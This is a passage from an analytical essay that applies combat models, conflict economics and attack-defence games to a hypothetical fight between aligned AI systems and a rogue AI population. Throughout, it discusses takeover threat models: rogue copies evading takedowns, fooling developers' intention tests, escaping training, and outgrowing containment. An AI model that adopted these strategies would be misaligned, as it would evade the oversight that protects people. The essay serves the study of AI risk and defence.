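In a 90:10 fight, these changes greatly reduce the individual quality the minority needs. Suppose a group reaches half its maximum killing rate when it outnumbers the enemy three to one. Under Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons's formula, the minority then needs 21 times the majority's individual quality, compared with 81 times under the square law. In another of their models, a group's losses depend equally on both sides' numbers, and a fighter's ability protects the fighter as much as it harms opponents. The minority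 then needs only three times the quality, which is less than even the linear law requires.

Terrain can also reduce the advantage of numbers. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Ant warfare*, ran battles in the strategy game *Age of Empires II*. Nine strong knights could defeat at most 50 weaker swordsmen on open ground, but up to 70 when barriers of water funnelled the swordsmen toward them. The researchers then put 20 large Australian meat ants against as many as 200 small Argentine ants. Fewer meat ants died in arenas with narrow wooden strips on the floor than in bare ones. This fits the idea that obstacles make a massed attack more like a series of duels.

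Small fights can also be erratic, and smooth equations describe them poorly. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* (Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues, 2014) reports another experiment, in which five ants of a species that is stronger in duels fought varying numbers of a weaker species. When the weaker species started with 13 ants, an average of 3.4 survived after five hours. When it started with 15, an average of 12.6 did. Each average covers only five battles, so chance may explain part of the jump.

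### What would fit a conflict between AI populations?

Nobody seems to have applied these laws to populations of AI agents yet, judging by a brief search of work from 2025 and 2026. Recent papers on the equations, such as *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025) and *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026), cover other topics. An online essay, *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, discusses aligned defensive AI facing unaligned attackers, but it focuses on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Any claim that Lanchester's laws fit AI conflict therefore rests on comparing assumptions, with no data to check it against.

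The square law applies only when attackers can see their targets and extra attackers are useful. Some hacking fits these conditions, since twenty agents looking for a flaw in the same server will probably find one sooner than a single agent would. But once they have the administrator's password, one agent can shut the server down and the other nineteen add nothing. The model of diminishing returns, in which the minority of ten needs 21 times the quality, therefore seems to fit hacking better than the pure square law, although nobody has measured the point at which extra agents stop helping.

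*AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people, and under the square law those extra numbers would be especially valuable. But deleting a copy is a less lasting loss than killing a soldier, because the copy's side can start another within minutes if it has a free chip and a stored version of the model. The lasting loss is of the chip, or of access to it.

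Identical copies also share their weaknesses. If an attacker finds an input that disables one copy, the same input may disable thousands, and a single attacker may be able to send it to all of them. A side's losses then depend mostly on how many vulnerable copies it runs, as in the logarithmic law, and a big majority of identical systems is no safer than a small group. A majority that runs several different models would lose only some of its systems to any one flaw.

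Replacement can stop the square law from working, because that law depends on losses building up. Suppose each of the ninety aligned systems can disable a tenth of a rogue copy per day, and each of the ten rogue copies can disable a tenth of an aligned system. Without replacement, the aligned side wins in just over a day. But it disables at most nine copies a day, so the rogue side stays at ten indefinitely if it can restart nine a day, and grows if it can restart more. The aligned side can break the stalemate by taking away the rogue side's chips or destroying its stored copies. A cloud company that closes the rogue AI's accounts might achieve more than another ninety systems attacking it would. Backups help the aligned side too, provided the attacker hasn't tampered with them.

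Deitchman's model is the closest match for a rogue AI on servers rented under false names. Banks and hospitals have to be reachable by their customers, so the rogue AI knows where to find them, while they have to search for it. If a misaligned AI is instead running inside its developer's own data centre, the developer knows where every copy is but may not know which copies are working against it. In that case, *b* depends on how well the developer can test a model's intentions, and adding searchers helps little if they all rely on a test the model can fool.

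Given the ammunition figures from Kursk, a side's compute should not be treated as its fighting force. Most chips on the aligned side would be busy with ordinary work when a conflict began. If only a tenth of its 90 percent share joined the fight, nine units would face the minority's ten, and under the square law the minority would win with about four units left. The other 81 units could still easily defeat those four, but only if their owners noticed in time and were willing to interrupt the chips' ordinary work.

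## The view that the poorer side closes the gap by fighting harder

Each side chooses how much of its compute to commit to a conflict. Lanchester's equations leave out that choice because they start with forces already in the field. Economists who study conflict focus on it. In their models, each side divides its resources between fighting and production, and the poorer side often has reason to put a larger fraction into fighting. A 9 to 1 lead in total compute could then shrink to about 2 to 1 in compute used for fighting.

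### From effort to odds

A contest success function is a formula that turns two sides' efforts into chances of winning, or into shares of a prize they can divide. In the most common version, the ratio form, a side that puts in effort *x* against an opponent's *y* wins with probability

*p* = *x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

The exponent *m*, the decisiveness of the contest, sets how much greater effort improves a side's chance of winning. If the two sides put in 90 and 10, the larger side wins 75 percent of the time at *m* = 0.5, 90 percent at *m* = 1 and 98.8 percent at *m* = 2. An *m* of 1 therefore matches the view that influence follows share, and any *m* above 1 gives the S-shaped curve, where the larger side's chance of winning exceeds its share. As *m* grows without limit, the larger side becomes certain to win, which is Lanchester's result.

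One way to think of *m* is as a measure of how little luck affects the outcome. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) describes a derivation that multiplies each side's effort by a random factor, and the side with the higher product wins. The less those factors vary, the higher *m* is. Garfinkel and Skaperdas then knew of no empirical estimates of functions relating effort to the chance of winning, but games and hacking tests now give some idea of *m* for AI systems.

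The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, set the ratio form against an alternative in which only the difference between the efforts matters:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*y* − *x*)))

In the difference form, *k* has the role that *m* has in the ratio form. With *k* at 0.04, a side that puts in 90 against 10 wins 96 percent of the time, but one that puts in 9 against 1 wins only 58 percent. The ratio form gives the same odds in both cases. A side that makes no effort is certain to lose in the ratio form if its opponent makes any, but in the difference form it still has some chance of winning (12 percent if the opponent puts in 50).

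Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons stay effective. He expected the difference form to fit better where the loser can hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. A rogue AI spread across rented servers, facing organisations with other priorities, seems closer to the second case.

If so, the weaker side may not fight harder. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66, and the second does best by spending nothing and keeping the 6.7 percent its opponent can't take. If *k* is low enough, it is also possible that neither side spends anything. Neither outcome can last in the ratio form, because the smallest effort wins the whole prize against an opponent who spends nothing.

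### The paradox of power

Most of the argument that poorer sides catch up uses the ratio form. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) observed that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones, and attributed this to their stronger incentive to fight.

In the model, each side divides its resources *R* between production and fighting, *F*. Whatever the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and the contest success function decides how they split it. In the simplest version, one unit of productive effort makes one unit of output, so side 1 receives

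*F*₁ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂) × (*R*₁ + *R*₂ − *F*₁ − *F*₂)

at *m* = 1. More fighting gets it a bigger slice of a smaller pie. Write *T* for the two sides' total resources and *S* for their total fighting effort. Side 1's best choice, given what side 2 does, is where the gain from one more unit of fighting equals the loss, which works out as *F*₂(*T* − *S*) = *F*₁*S*. Side 2's condition is the same with the labels swapped, *F*₁(*T* − *S*) = *F*₂*S*. Both can hold only if *F*₁ = *F*₂, and putting that back in shows that each side spends *T*/4.

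So the two sides put the same amount into fighting, however unequal their resources, and each takes half the output. With resources of 70 and 30, each puts 25 into fighting. The richer side produces 45 and the poorer side produces 5, so each gets 25 of the total 50.

The poorer side can put *T*/4 into fighting only while it holds at least a quarter of the total, so the equal split lasts until the richer side is three times as rich. Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, calls this the strong form of the paradox. In the weak form, which applies beyond 3 to 1, the poorer side puts everything it has into fighting and still falls behind, but by less than the gap in resources.

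When the richer side has 90 units and the poorer side has 10, the poorer side spends all 10 on fighting. The richer side's best reply, *F*, solves *F*² + 20*F* − 900 = 0, which gives 21.6 units. The poorer side then takes 10/31.6, or about 32 percent, of an output of 68.4. It ends up with 21.6 units, more than twice what it started with, and the richer side ends up with 46.8.

By the same algebra, when resources are split more unevenly than 3 to 1, the poorer side's share of output is the square root of its share of resources.

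| Resources (richer : poorer) | Part of its resources the richer side spends on fighting | Part the poorer side spends | Poorer side's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 42% | 63% | 50% |
| 75:25 | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| 90:10 | 24% | 100% | 32% |
| 99:1 | 9% | 100% | 10% |
| 99.9:0.1 | 3% | 100% | 3% |

Under these assumptions, the aligned side would need 99.99 percent of the resources to hold a misaligned side to 1 percent of the output. Christiano did similar arithmetic because he worried that humans spend most of their wealth on other things, but he assumed this low spending as a fact about people. In Hirshleifer's model, the richer side holds back because it benefits from doing so. It produces nearly everything in the pool, so each unit of resources it moves into fighting shrinks the pool, and most of the lost output would have been its own.

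The paradox is that the poorer side gains relative to the richer one, but it can still end up with less than it would have had in peace. With resources of 70 and 30, the poorer side gets 25 units, less than the 30 it could have made if both sides had left each other alone. It gains in absolute terms from conflict only when the richer side has more than three times its resources. A rogue AI with a tenth of the compute would be well beyond that point.

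Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that being bad at production, like being poor, makes a side fight harder, since it gives up less output by fighting. When *m* = 1 and neither side has put all its resources into fighting, a side that produces half as much per unit of resources as its rival puts 1.4 times as much into fighting and has a 59 percent chance of winning. A rogue AI that can't sign contracts or openly sell its work might well be the less productive side.

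### When the paradox fails

Decisiveness is the first thing that can undo the result. In Hirshleifer's account, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when *m* is high enough. For two equally productive sides, Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the general condition for the equal split, which is that the poorer side must hold more than *m*/(*m* + 2) of what the richer side has. The limit is thus 5 to 1 at *m* = 0.5 and 2 to 1 at *m* = 2. Working out the 90:10 case for several values of *m* gives these shares:

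| Decisiveness (*m*) | Poorer side's chance if both sides spend everything on fighting | Poorer side's share if each side chooses its best mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 44% |
| 1 | 10% | 32% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 7% |

A side with a tenth of the resources therefore gets more than a tenth of the output until *m* reaches about 3, and less after that. At high *m*, the outcome also depends heavily on how the sides divide their resources between fighting and production. At *m* = 2, a poorer side that would have about one chance in eighty in an all-out fight can expect a sixth of the output if its opponent also puts some resources into production.

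The common pool is a stranger assumption. Heley (2022) points out in *The Paradox of Power* that the equations imply either side can capture all income. A rogue AI could steal money or computing time, but it can't steal most of what a hospital does. Suppose that only a fifth of each side's output can be captured. At 90:10 and *m* = 1, each side then does best by spending 5 units on fighting, and the poorer side ends up with 13 units out of 90, or 14 percent, which is only slightly more than its 10 percent share of resources. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the equal split may not hold when the two sides' contributions complement each other in production, as they might between trading partners.

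The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* cover a fight over a prize of fixed value that neither side produces, with *m* = 1 and each side keeping whatever it doesn't spend. If both sides have enough resources, each spends a quarter of the prize's value. For example, if the sides have 90 and 10 and the prize is worth 40, both spend 10 and the odds are even. If the prize is worth 100, the poorer side spends everything and has a 32 percent chance of winning. At 1,000, the richer side also spends everything, and the poorer side's chance drops to 10 percent, which equals its share of the resources.

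With AI, the prize people usually have in mind is control over the long-run future. On these numbers, a side that values that control at more than ten times the world's present resources should put all its resources into the conflict, and the paradox disappears. The paradox remains if the majority treats the conflict as one expense among many, as governments and companies might if a rogue AI looks like an expensive nuisance.

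The richer side may also want to eliminate the other side rather than coexist with it. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) argue that the more an actor values future income, the more it gains from eliminating an opponent, and the more likely conflict becomes. In the 90:10 case, if the contest repeats every year, the richer side gets 46.8 units a year indefinitely by fighting at its usual level. If it instead gives up a year's output for a single all-out fight, it has a 90 percent chance at *m* = 1 of removing the opponent and producing 90 units a year afterwards. That is an expected 81 units a year, enough to make up for the lost year in under a year and a half.

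The majority still has a 10 percent chance of losing. A firm might accept that chance of losing everything, but a society that would lose its future should not, at least if it has an alternative. At *m* = 2 the risk falls to 1.2 percent, so high decisiveness makes elimination a much more attractive plan for the majority.

### A test in the laboratory

People seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) ran 24 experiments with 279 participants and found support for the paradox of power. The participants' choices were much closer to the model's prediction for self-interested players than to the cooperative outcome, in which both sides fight less and share a larger output.

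Later work suggests the fit isn't perfect. In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017), participants divided their endowments between production and protection and then bargained. If the talks failed, they entered a winner-take-all contest. Most spent too much on preparing for a breakdown, and many then compromised even when fighting would have paid better.

These experiments are decent evidence that unequal players respond to the incentives Hirshleifer described, and that the result doesn't depend on players being perfectly rational. They can't show whether a government would recognise that it was in a contest, because the participants already knew they had an opponent, as well as the rules and payoffs. The owner of a compromised data centre may know none of this.

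### LeCun's specialised defender

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, made an argument that points the other way. In a 2016 post that *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces in full, he imagined that someone had built a malevolent general AI and proposed a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that with the same amount of compute, the narrow AI would win, because it could devote all its power to that goal while the general AI had to spend some of its resources on taking over the world.

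The majority is the distracted party in Hirshleifer's model, whereas in LeCun's argument it is the attacker. To put LeCun's case into the ratio form, suppose each AI has 50 units of compute and the hostile one needs half of its units for its other aims. The contest is then 50 against 25, and the defender wins 67 percent of the time at *m* = 1 and 80 percent at *m* = 2. Distraction alone therefore gives the defender a solid advantage, but one far from the certain victory implied by LeCun's closing word, "Checkmate".

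LeCun had given the post a mock label marking it as not really serious. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the label to cover the defender idea, so he explicitly set that idea aside and replied to LeCun's other claims. He agreed that any such risk was probably decades away, but denied that anyone he knew was worried about malevolent AI. Their concern was that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so an AI could do great harm while pursuing an aim unrelated to harming people.

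Muehlhauser didn't apply this point to the defender, but in that case it supports arguments on both sides. An AI that wants something other than a fight would rather use its resources elsewhere, as LeCun assumed. But if losing would end its chances of getting anything it wants, it has strong reason to put off its other aims until it has won. Pursuing some of those aims can also help it fight. Breaking into servers, for example, gains it compute and can cripple the defender.

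LeCun repeated the idea in 2019, this time without the label. In an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that a machine built solely to neutralise an evil superintelligent one would win every time with similar computing resources, "because specialized machines always beat general ones". This claim about skill is weaker than the separate claim about distraction. The examples in the 2016 post were a chess toy, a plant recogniser and programs for Go and *Jeopardy!*, all of which do a task someone has fixed in advance. A hostile AI could choose between hacking, fraud and persuasion, so a defender that could handle all of them would no longer be very narrow. Hugging Face's security team turned to a general-purpose model for help when OpenAI's agents attacked the company in July 2026.

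The neuroscientist Tony Zador took LeCun's side in the debate and proposed "protector robots" that would be at least as well armed as any robot that might turn on people. They were meant partly as a deterrent, since they would make an attack riskier for the attacker. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the solution "frankly terrifying". Russell didn't explain why, but Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, understood him to mean that the defenders would have weapons and could be misaligned themselves. LeCun answered that the defenders would be more like police than an army, with jurisdiction only over AI systems.

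That answer limits the defender's purpose, which doesn't help if the defender stops obeying the limit. Suppose an aligned side with 90 percent of compute gives 20 percentage points to a defensive AI that turns out to be misaligned and joins the rogue AI. The split goes from 90:10 to 70:30, which is enough for the misaligned side to claim half the output in Hirshleifer's model at *m* = 1.

If the defender can be trusted, the two arguments are more compatible than they first appear, because LeCun assumed equal compute, while Hirshleifer's model is about how much the richer side would choose to provide. An aligned side with 90 units could match a rogue AI that has 10 and keep 80 for everything else. At *m* = 1, its best choice in the model is to provide about 22. Most of the aligned side's compute would still go to other work, but it could dedicate part of it to the fight, provided it knows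 there is a rogue AI and can move the chips in time.

How far the rogue AI can specialise in fighting depends on how it gets its compute. If it steals the chips, it could put all 10 units into the fight, and a defender with 20 would win 67 percent of the time at *m* = 1 and 80 percent at *m* = 2. An AI that rents its chips has to earn the rent, and if that takes half its capacity, the defender's chances rise to 80 and 94 percent.

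## The view that defenders need many times the attacker's resources

A rogue AI could use all its resources to attack one of many targets, rather than confronting a defender directly, as LeCun imagined it would. The defenders would have to guard every target without knowing which one it would attack. If losing any one target were fatal, the defenders might not be safe even with 99 percent of the compute.

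### Colonel Blotto

The standard model of this problem is the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two players each divide a fixed budget across several battlefields without seeing the other's choice. Whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it, however small the margin, and each player tries to win as many as possible.

Suppose each player has six units to divide among three fields. A split of 2, 2 and 2 loses two fields to 3, 3 and 0. The 3, 3 and 0 split loses two fields to 4, 0 and 2, which loses two to 0, 3 and 3. Every plan loses to some other plan, so a predictable player will do badly, and a good player divides the budget at random.

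Borel gave both players the same budget. Roberson (2006), in *The Colonel Blotto game*, solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more equally valued fields. In his solution, the richer player bids a random amount between zero and twice its average on each field. The poorer player abandons most fields and bids in the same range on the rest. Roberson and Kvasov (2008) also use this solution in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*. If the budgets are 9 to 1, the poorer player abandons any given field eight times out of nine. It wins half the time where it competes, so on average it takes half of one ninth of the fields, or 5.6 percent. In general, the poorer player's average share of the fields is half the ratio of its budget to the richer player's.

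At 9 to 1, this holds only if there are more than 18 fields. By the formula in Roberson (2010), *Errata*, the poorer player takes an average of 4.2 percent of the fields if there are 12 and 2 percent if there are 10. With eight or fewer it takes none, because the richer player can bid more than the poorer player's whole budget on every field at once.

Blotto alone therefore does not favour the weaker player. A player with a tenth of the total resources wins only 5.6 percent of the fields, or five or six out of 100. That player loses badly if each field is worth a hundredth of the prize, but wins if the richer player needs to win every field.

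### When one breach is enough

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied a contest in which the defender must hold every front, while the attacker needs to win only one. They found that with many fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if it has an advantage on each one. Sometimes the defender does best to surrender without a fight.

If the outcomes are independent, a defender with a 99 percent chance of holding each of 100 targets has only a 37 percent chance of holding all of them. To have a 99 percent chance of holding them all, it would need a 99.99 percent chance of holding each one.

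Suppose the defender has 99 units of compute, the attacker has one, and there are 99 targets. If the defender spreads its units evenly, each target gets one. When each side's chance of winning is proportional to its effort (*m* = 1), an attacker that puts its unit into a single target has a 50 percent chance of taking it. The attacker does better by spreading its unit over all 99 targets. Each target then holds with 99 percent probability, but all of them hold only 37 percent of the time. At *m* = 2, spreading succeeds only about 1 percent of the time, while concentrating on one target still gives the attacker a 50 percent chance.

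The next table shows how large a resource advantage the defender needs if it spreads its resources evenly and must hold whichever single target the attacker picks.

| Targets | 90% chance of holding, *m* = 1 | 90%, *m* = 2 | 99%, *m* = 1 | 99%, *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 10 | 90 to 1 | 30 to 1 | 990 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 100 | 900 to 1 | 300 to 1 | 9,900 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

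With an advantage of 900 to 1, the defender holds 99.9 percent of all compute. Higher decisiveness helps the defender, but the ratio it needs still rises in proportion to the number of targets.

Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, let both sides decide how much to spend. Neither has a fixed budget, the side that commits more to a target wins it, and one breach is again enough. They found that the attacker never attacks more than one target at a time, and picks that target at random. The defender comes out ahead only if winning is worth more to it than to the attacker by a factor larger than the number of targets. (Cheaper forces would help it in the same way.)

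When a defender has 100 targets to protect and exactly 100 times as much at stake as the attacker, it spends on average 100 times as much as the attacker, loses half the time and gains nothing overall. If it has 400 times as much at stake, it spends the same amount on average, but the attacker attacks only a quarter of the time, so the defender loses one time in eight. If it has only 50 times as much at stake, its best strategy is to leave all the targets undefended half the time.

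Defenders with 90 percent of the compute can use at most nine times as much as a rogue AI that puts all of its 10 percent into an attack. This limit applies even though people might well value their survival hundreds of times more than the AI values that particular attack.

### Is one domain enough?

The essay *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* applies similar reasoning to an AI takeover. Its "single domain theorem" holds that the whole defence fails if attackers can beat defenders in any one domain sufficient for takeover. Such domains include hacking, manipulating people, long-term planning and inventing new technology.

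Put that way, the theorem is true almost by definition, because "sufficient for takeover" is one of its conditions. Evidence is still needed on whether any single domain is sufficient. In the essay's hypothetical, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do so again. That plan requires several successes in a row, in more than one domain, and defenders can stop it by preventing any one of them.

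An attacker's chance of success rises with the number of routes it can try and falls with the number of steps in each route. Suppose each route has three steps and an attacking AI has a 30 percent chance of getting through each step. A given route then works 2.7 percent of the time, and if the AI can try ten such routes independently, at least one works 24 percent of the time. If the defenders cut the chance at each step to 10 percent, the chance that at least one of the ten routes works falls to 1 percent.

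Strength in biology is more likely to be sufficient by itself. The essay suggests that making an extremely deadly pathogen might be enough, though it concedes that nobody knows how strong an AI would have to be in any one domain. Whether this is right depends on what counts as prevailing. Releasing such a pathogen could cause a catastrophe, but it would not by itself give the AI control of the power plants and chip factories it needs, and it might kill the people who run them.

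Most of what defenders own is also not critical in this sense. A rogue AI that breaks into one hospital does real harm but does not gain control of the other hospitals or the army. The number of targets in the table should therefore include only those whose loss would decide the conflict. If there are five of them, a 90 percent chance of holding them requires an advantage of 45 to 1 at *m* = 1 and 15 to 1 at *m* = 2. Both ratios are large, but an aligned side with 98 percent of the compute would meet either one.

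### Reserves, backups and shared fixes

The defender in these examples spreads its units evenly in advance, which is a poor plan if it can move them. Suppose the defender with 99 units and 99 targets keeps half its units in reserve. If the reserve reaches the right target in time, the defender has 50 units against the attacker's one and wins 98 percent of the time at *m* = 1. If the reserve arrives too late, the defender wins a third of the time. Against an attacker that concentrates on one target, keeping the reserve beats an even spread if the reserve arrives in time in at least 26 percent of attacks.

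Compute can move much faster than tanks, since a cloud company can give a server new work in moments. Permission may be slower. The multipolar essay points out that a private security company's AI may have few legal options outside its clients' own servers, and that a police AI could act only within its territory and after a crime. A rogue AI could ignore such limits. (Defenders have some advantages that it lacks, such as lawful funding and the cooperation of the authorities.)

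Deception can also keep reserves in the wrong place. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of the 1944 Normandy landings. A long Allied disinformation campaign forced the German army to spread its troops over many possible landing sites, which let the Allies outnumber them at the real ones.

Backups reduce a defender's exposure. Kovenock and Roberson also consider groups of targets in which the attacker has to win every one, such as a city's water supplies when any one of them is enough. In their model, a group of five such targets adds only a fifth as much to the defender's exposure as a single indispensable target. If each of 100 vital services has five independent supplies, the defender breaks even with an advantage in stakes of 20 instead of 100.

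The same logic applies to layered defence, where the layers in front of a target take the place of backups. It doesn't hold if the layers share a weakness, as copies of one AI model would.

The likeness between copies of a program can also help the defender. A soldier guarding one bridge does nothing for the next, but once a developer fixes a flaw in a program, the same fix can protect every copy. If a million servers run that program, the developer has one set of flaws to find, not a million sets. The cost of finding flaws then depends on how many different programs there are, and hardly at all on the number of servers. Owners still have to install the fix, and an attacker has an opening until they do. (What software defence costs in practice is a separate question.)

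### More investment on both sides

Most of the calculations so far depend only on the ratio between the two sides' resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the total also matters, because raising both sides' investment by the same factor can first favour attack and then defence.

One of their models concerns undiscovered flaws in software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and fixes *D*, and what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds. The attacker can then expect to have

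*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that it can use. For a program with 100 flaws, this gives the following results:

| Flaws the defender fixes | Usable flaws if the attacker makes an equal effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes a ninth of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.8 |
| 90 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more effort gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Later, the defender begins to run out of flaws to fix and has already fixed most of those the attacker finds. A defender with a 9 to 1 advantage can therefore be fairly unsafe when it has fixed half the flaws and quite safe when it has fixed 99 percent of them. A defender that can fix only 90 percent would need an 81 to 1 advantage to be as safe as the one that has fixed 99 percent.

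Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, an attacker needs to outnumber the defender two to one at a crossing to break through, and no more than one division fits at each. If both sides have two divisions, the defender can place only a fifth of a division at each crossing, and 1.2 divisions get through. If both have five, the defender can place half a division at each crossing, and nothing gets through.

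Four conditions together are enough to produce the pattern. First, the defender can hold any target it fully covers. Second, with enough investment, it can fully cover every target. Third, with less investment, it leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attack as a whole succeeds if the attacker gets through any gap, and fails otherwise.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping its missile, an average of one missile gets through when ten interceptors face ten missiles, and ten get through when a hundred face a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to form a solid wall, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. In that case, more investment by both sides would keep favouring the attacker.

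The defender's prospects look much better with software flaws, as long as developers don't add new flaws faster than they remove old ones. Automated tools may help the defender further, because attackers and defenders using similar tools would tend to find the same flaws. Even so, Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about which side AI will help.

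It is less clear whether defenders could ever cover every way of tricking people or making them ill. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and pathogens for future work. No one can find and fix all of a person's weaknesses, so defending against persuasion may be more like missile defence than like securing software.

### Buterin and Kokotajlo on defenders with AI

An attack that would overwhelm today's defences might fail against defences built with advanced AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this point in an essay criticising *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's darker ending, a misaligned AI releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and kills nearly everyone. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

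Buterin mainly objects to the assumption that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put air filters and sensors in buildings. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid testing by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

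Those figures are rough guesses, and Buterin doesn't promise humans a clean victory. He thinks a good chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an AI from attacking if it already has a comfortable position. He also names three preconditions. Physical security must be run by local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control. The AI must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and unable to control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

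He is optimistic about the second because he expects developers to use AI to find bugs in critical code before releasing it. That fits the last rows of the flaw table. His evidence that software is moving in that direction is weaker, since it includes a trend line for bug rates that he took from a chatbot's survey.

Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully. But he expected no such rival to exist, because the leading company would probably have absorbed or beaten its competitors by then. Even if one did exist, he feared that a six-month lag would make it lose. Tom Davidson replied that building factories and other physical infrastructure would take years, so a lag of six months seemed fine.

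Other commenters doubted that the defences would appear at all. Abram Demski noted that the best AIs in the scenario are allied with one another, so they could fail to develop technology that would block their takeover, or develop a poor version of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem arose.

Much of this disagreement is about who holds the compute. Kokotajlo describes a world in which misaligned AIs control nearly all of the best systems, while Buterin's argument requires defenders to be close behind or ahead. If aligned AIs have 90 percent of the compute and are as capable as the rogue ones, most of Kokotajlo's objection no longer applies. He says it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned as long as the most powerful ones are not. But he also believes that attack generally beats defence in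 AI, and he wants countries to coordinate on its development.

Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about what defenders should do with their resources. Buterin would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than hunt down attackers, because he fears that a power strong enough to hunt them all could itself become the threat. Kokotajlo answered that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* warns against relying too heavily on defensive technology. It argues that whether a technology favours attack or defence isn't fixed, and that some defensive technologies, such as anti-ballistic missiles, can be very destabilising.

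Protecting potential victims means covering every target, which is why the required ratios are so large. An aligned side that instead attacks the rogue AI's chips can choose where to fight, so it can use its full compute advantage. But it has to find those chips first, and if it wants to destroy the rogue AI completely, it can't miss a single copy. If 100 copies are hidden independently and a search has a 99 percent chance of finding each one, it will find all of them only 37 percent of the time.

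## The view that a small foothold can outgrow its containment

A copy that escapes a search is dangerous mainly because it can make more copies. If a rogue AI's compute grows faster than everyone else's, starting with less only delays when it catches up. In 2024 METR considered a scenario in which AI agents acquire resources, evade shutdown and grow until they can do the work of millions of people. It found no decisive barriers to growth on that scale, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki.

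### Growth rates and the starting share

Suppose the rest of the world has *R* times as much compute as a rogue population. The rogue population doubles its compute every *u* months, and the rest doubles every *v* months. The number of months until the two are equal is

log₂(*R*) / (1/*u* − 1/*v*)

The numerator is how many doublings the rogue population is behind, and the denominator is how many it gains each month.

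The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months, according to *AI chip production*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a rogue AI population that starts with 0.1 percent of compute and doubles monthly would catch up in about 12 months. If takedowns slowed its doubling time to two months, it would need about 28 months.

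| Rogue population's starting share | Doubles every month | Doubles every two months | Doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 months | 19 months | 23 years |
| 0.1% | 12 months | 28 months | 35 years |
| 0.01% | 16 months | 37 months | 47 years |

If a small population doubles every month, cutting its starting share to a tenth means it catches up with the larger one only about four months later. If it starts at 0.1 percent, doubling every two months instead of every month delays it by 16 months. If it doubles every seven months or more slowly, it never catches up.

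Growth in the rest of the world's compute may be slowing. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months. If growth in total capacity slowed to that pace, the 12 and 28 months would become 11 and 26, so a slowdown in chip production would help the rogue population a little.

Britain is one historical example of a small player growing much faster than the rest. Its share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). But no coalition was trying to shut down British factories at the time.

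### When size makes growth faster

Nothing so far explains why the smaller side should grow faster. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin pointed out that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, so that the growth rate rises over time, an AI that is slightly ahead pulls further ahead.

Forethought illustrates this with an equation in which a country with starting output *Y*₀ has, after time *t*,

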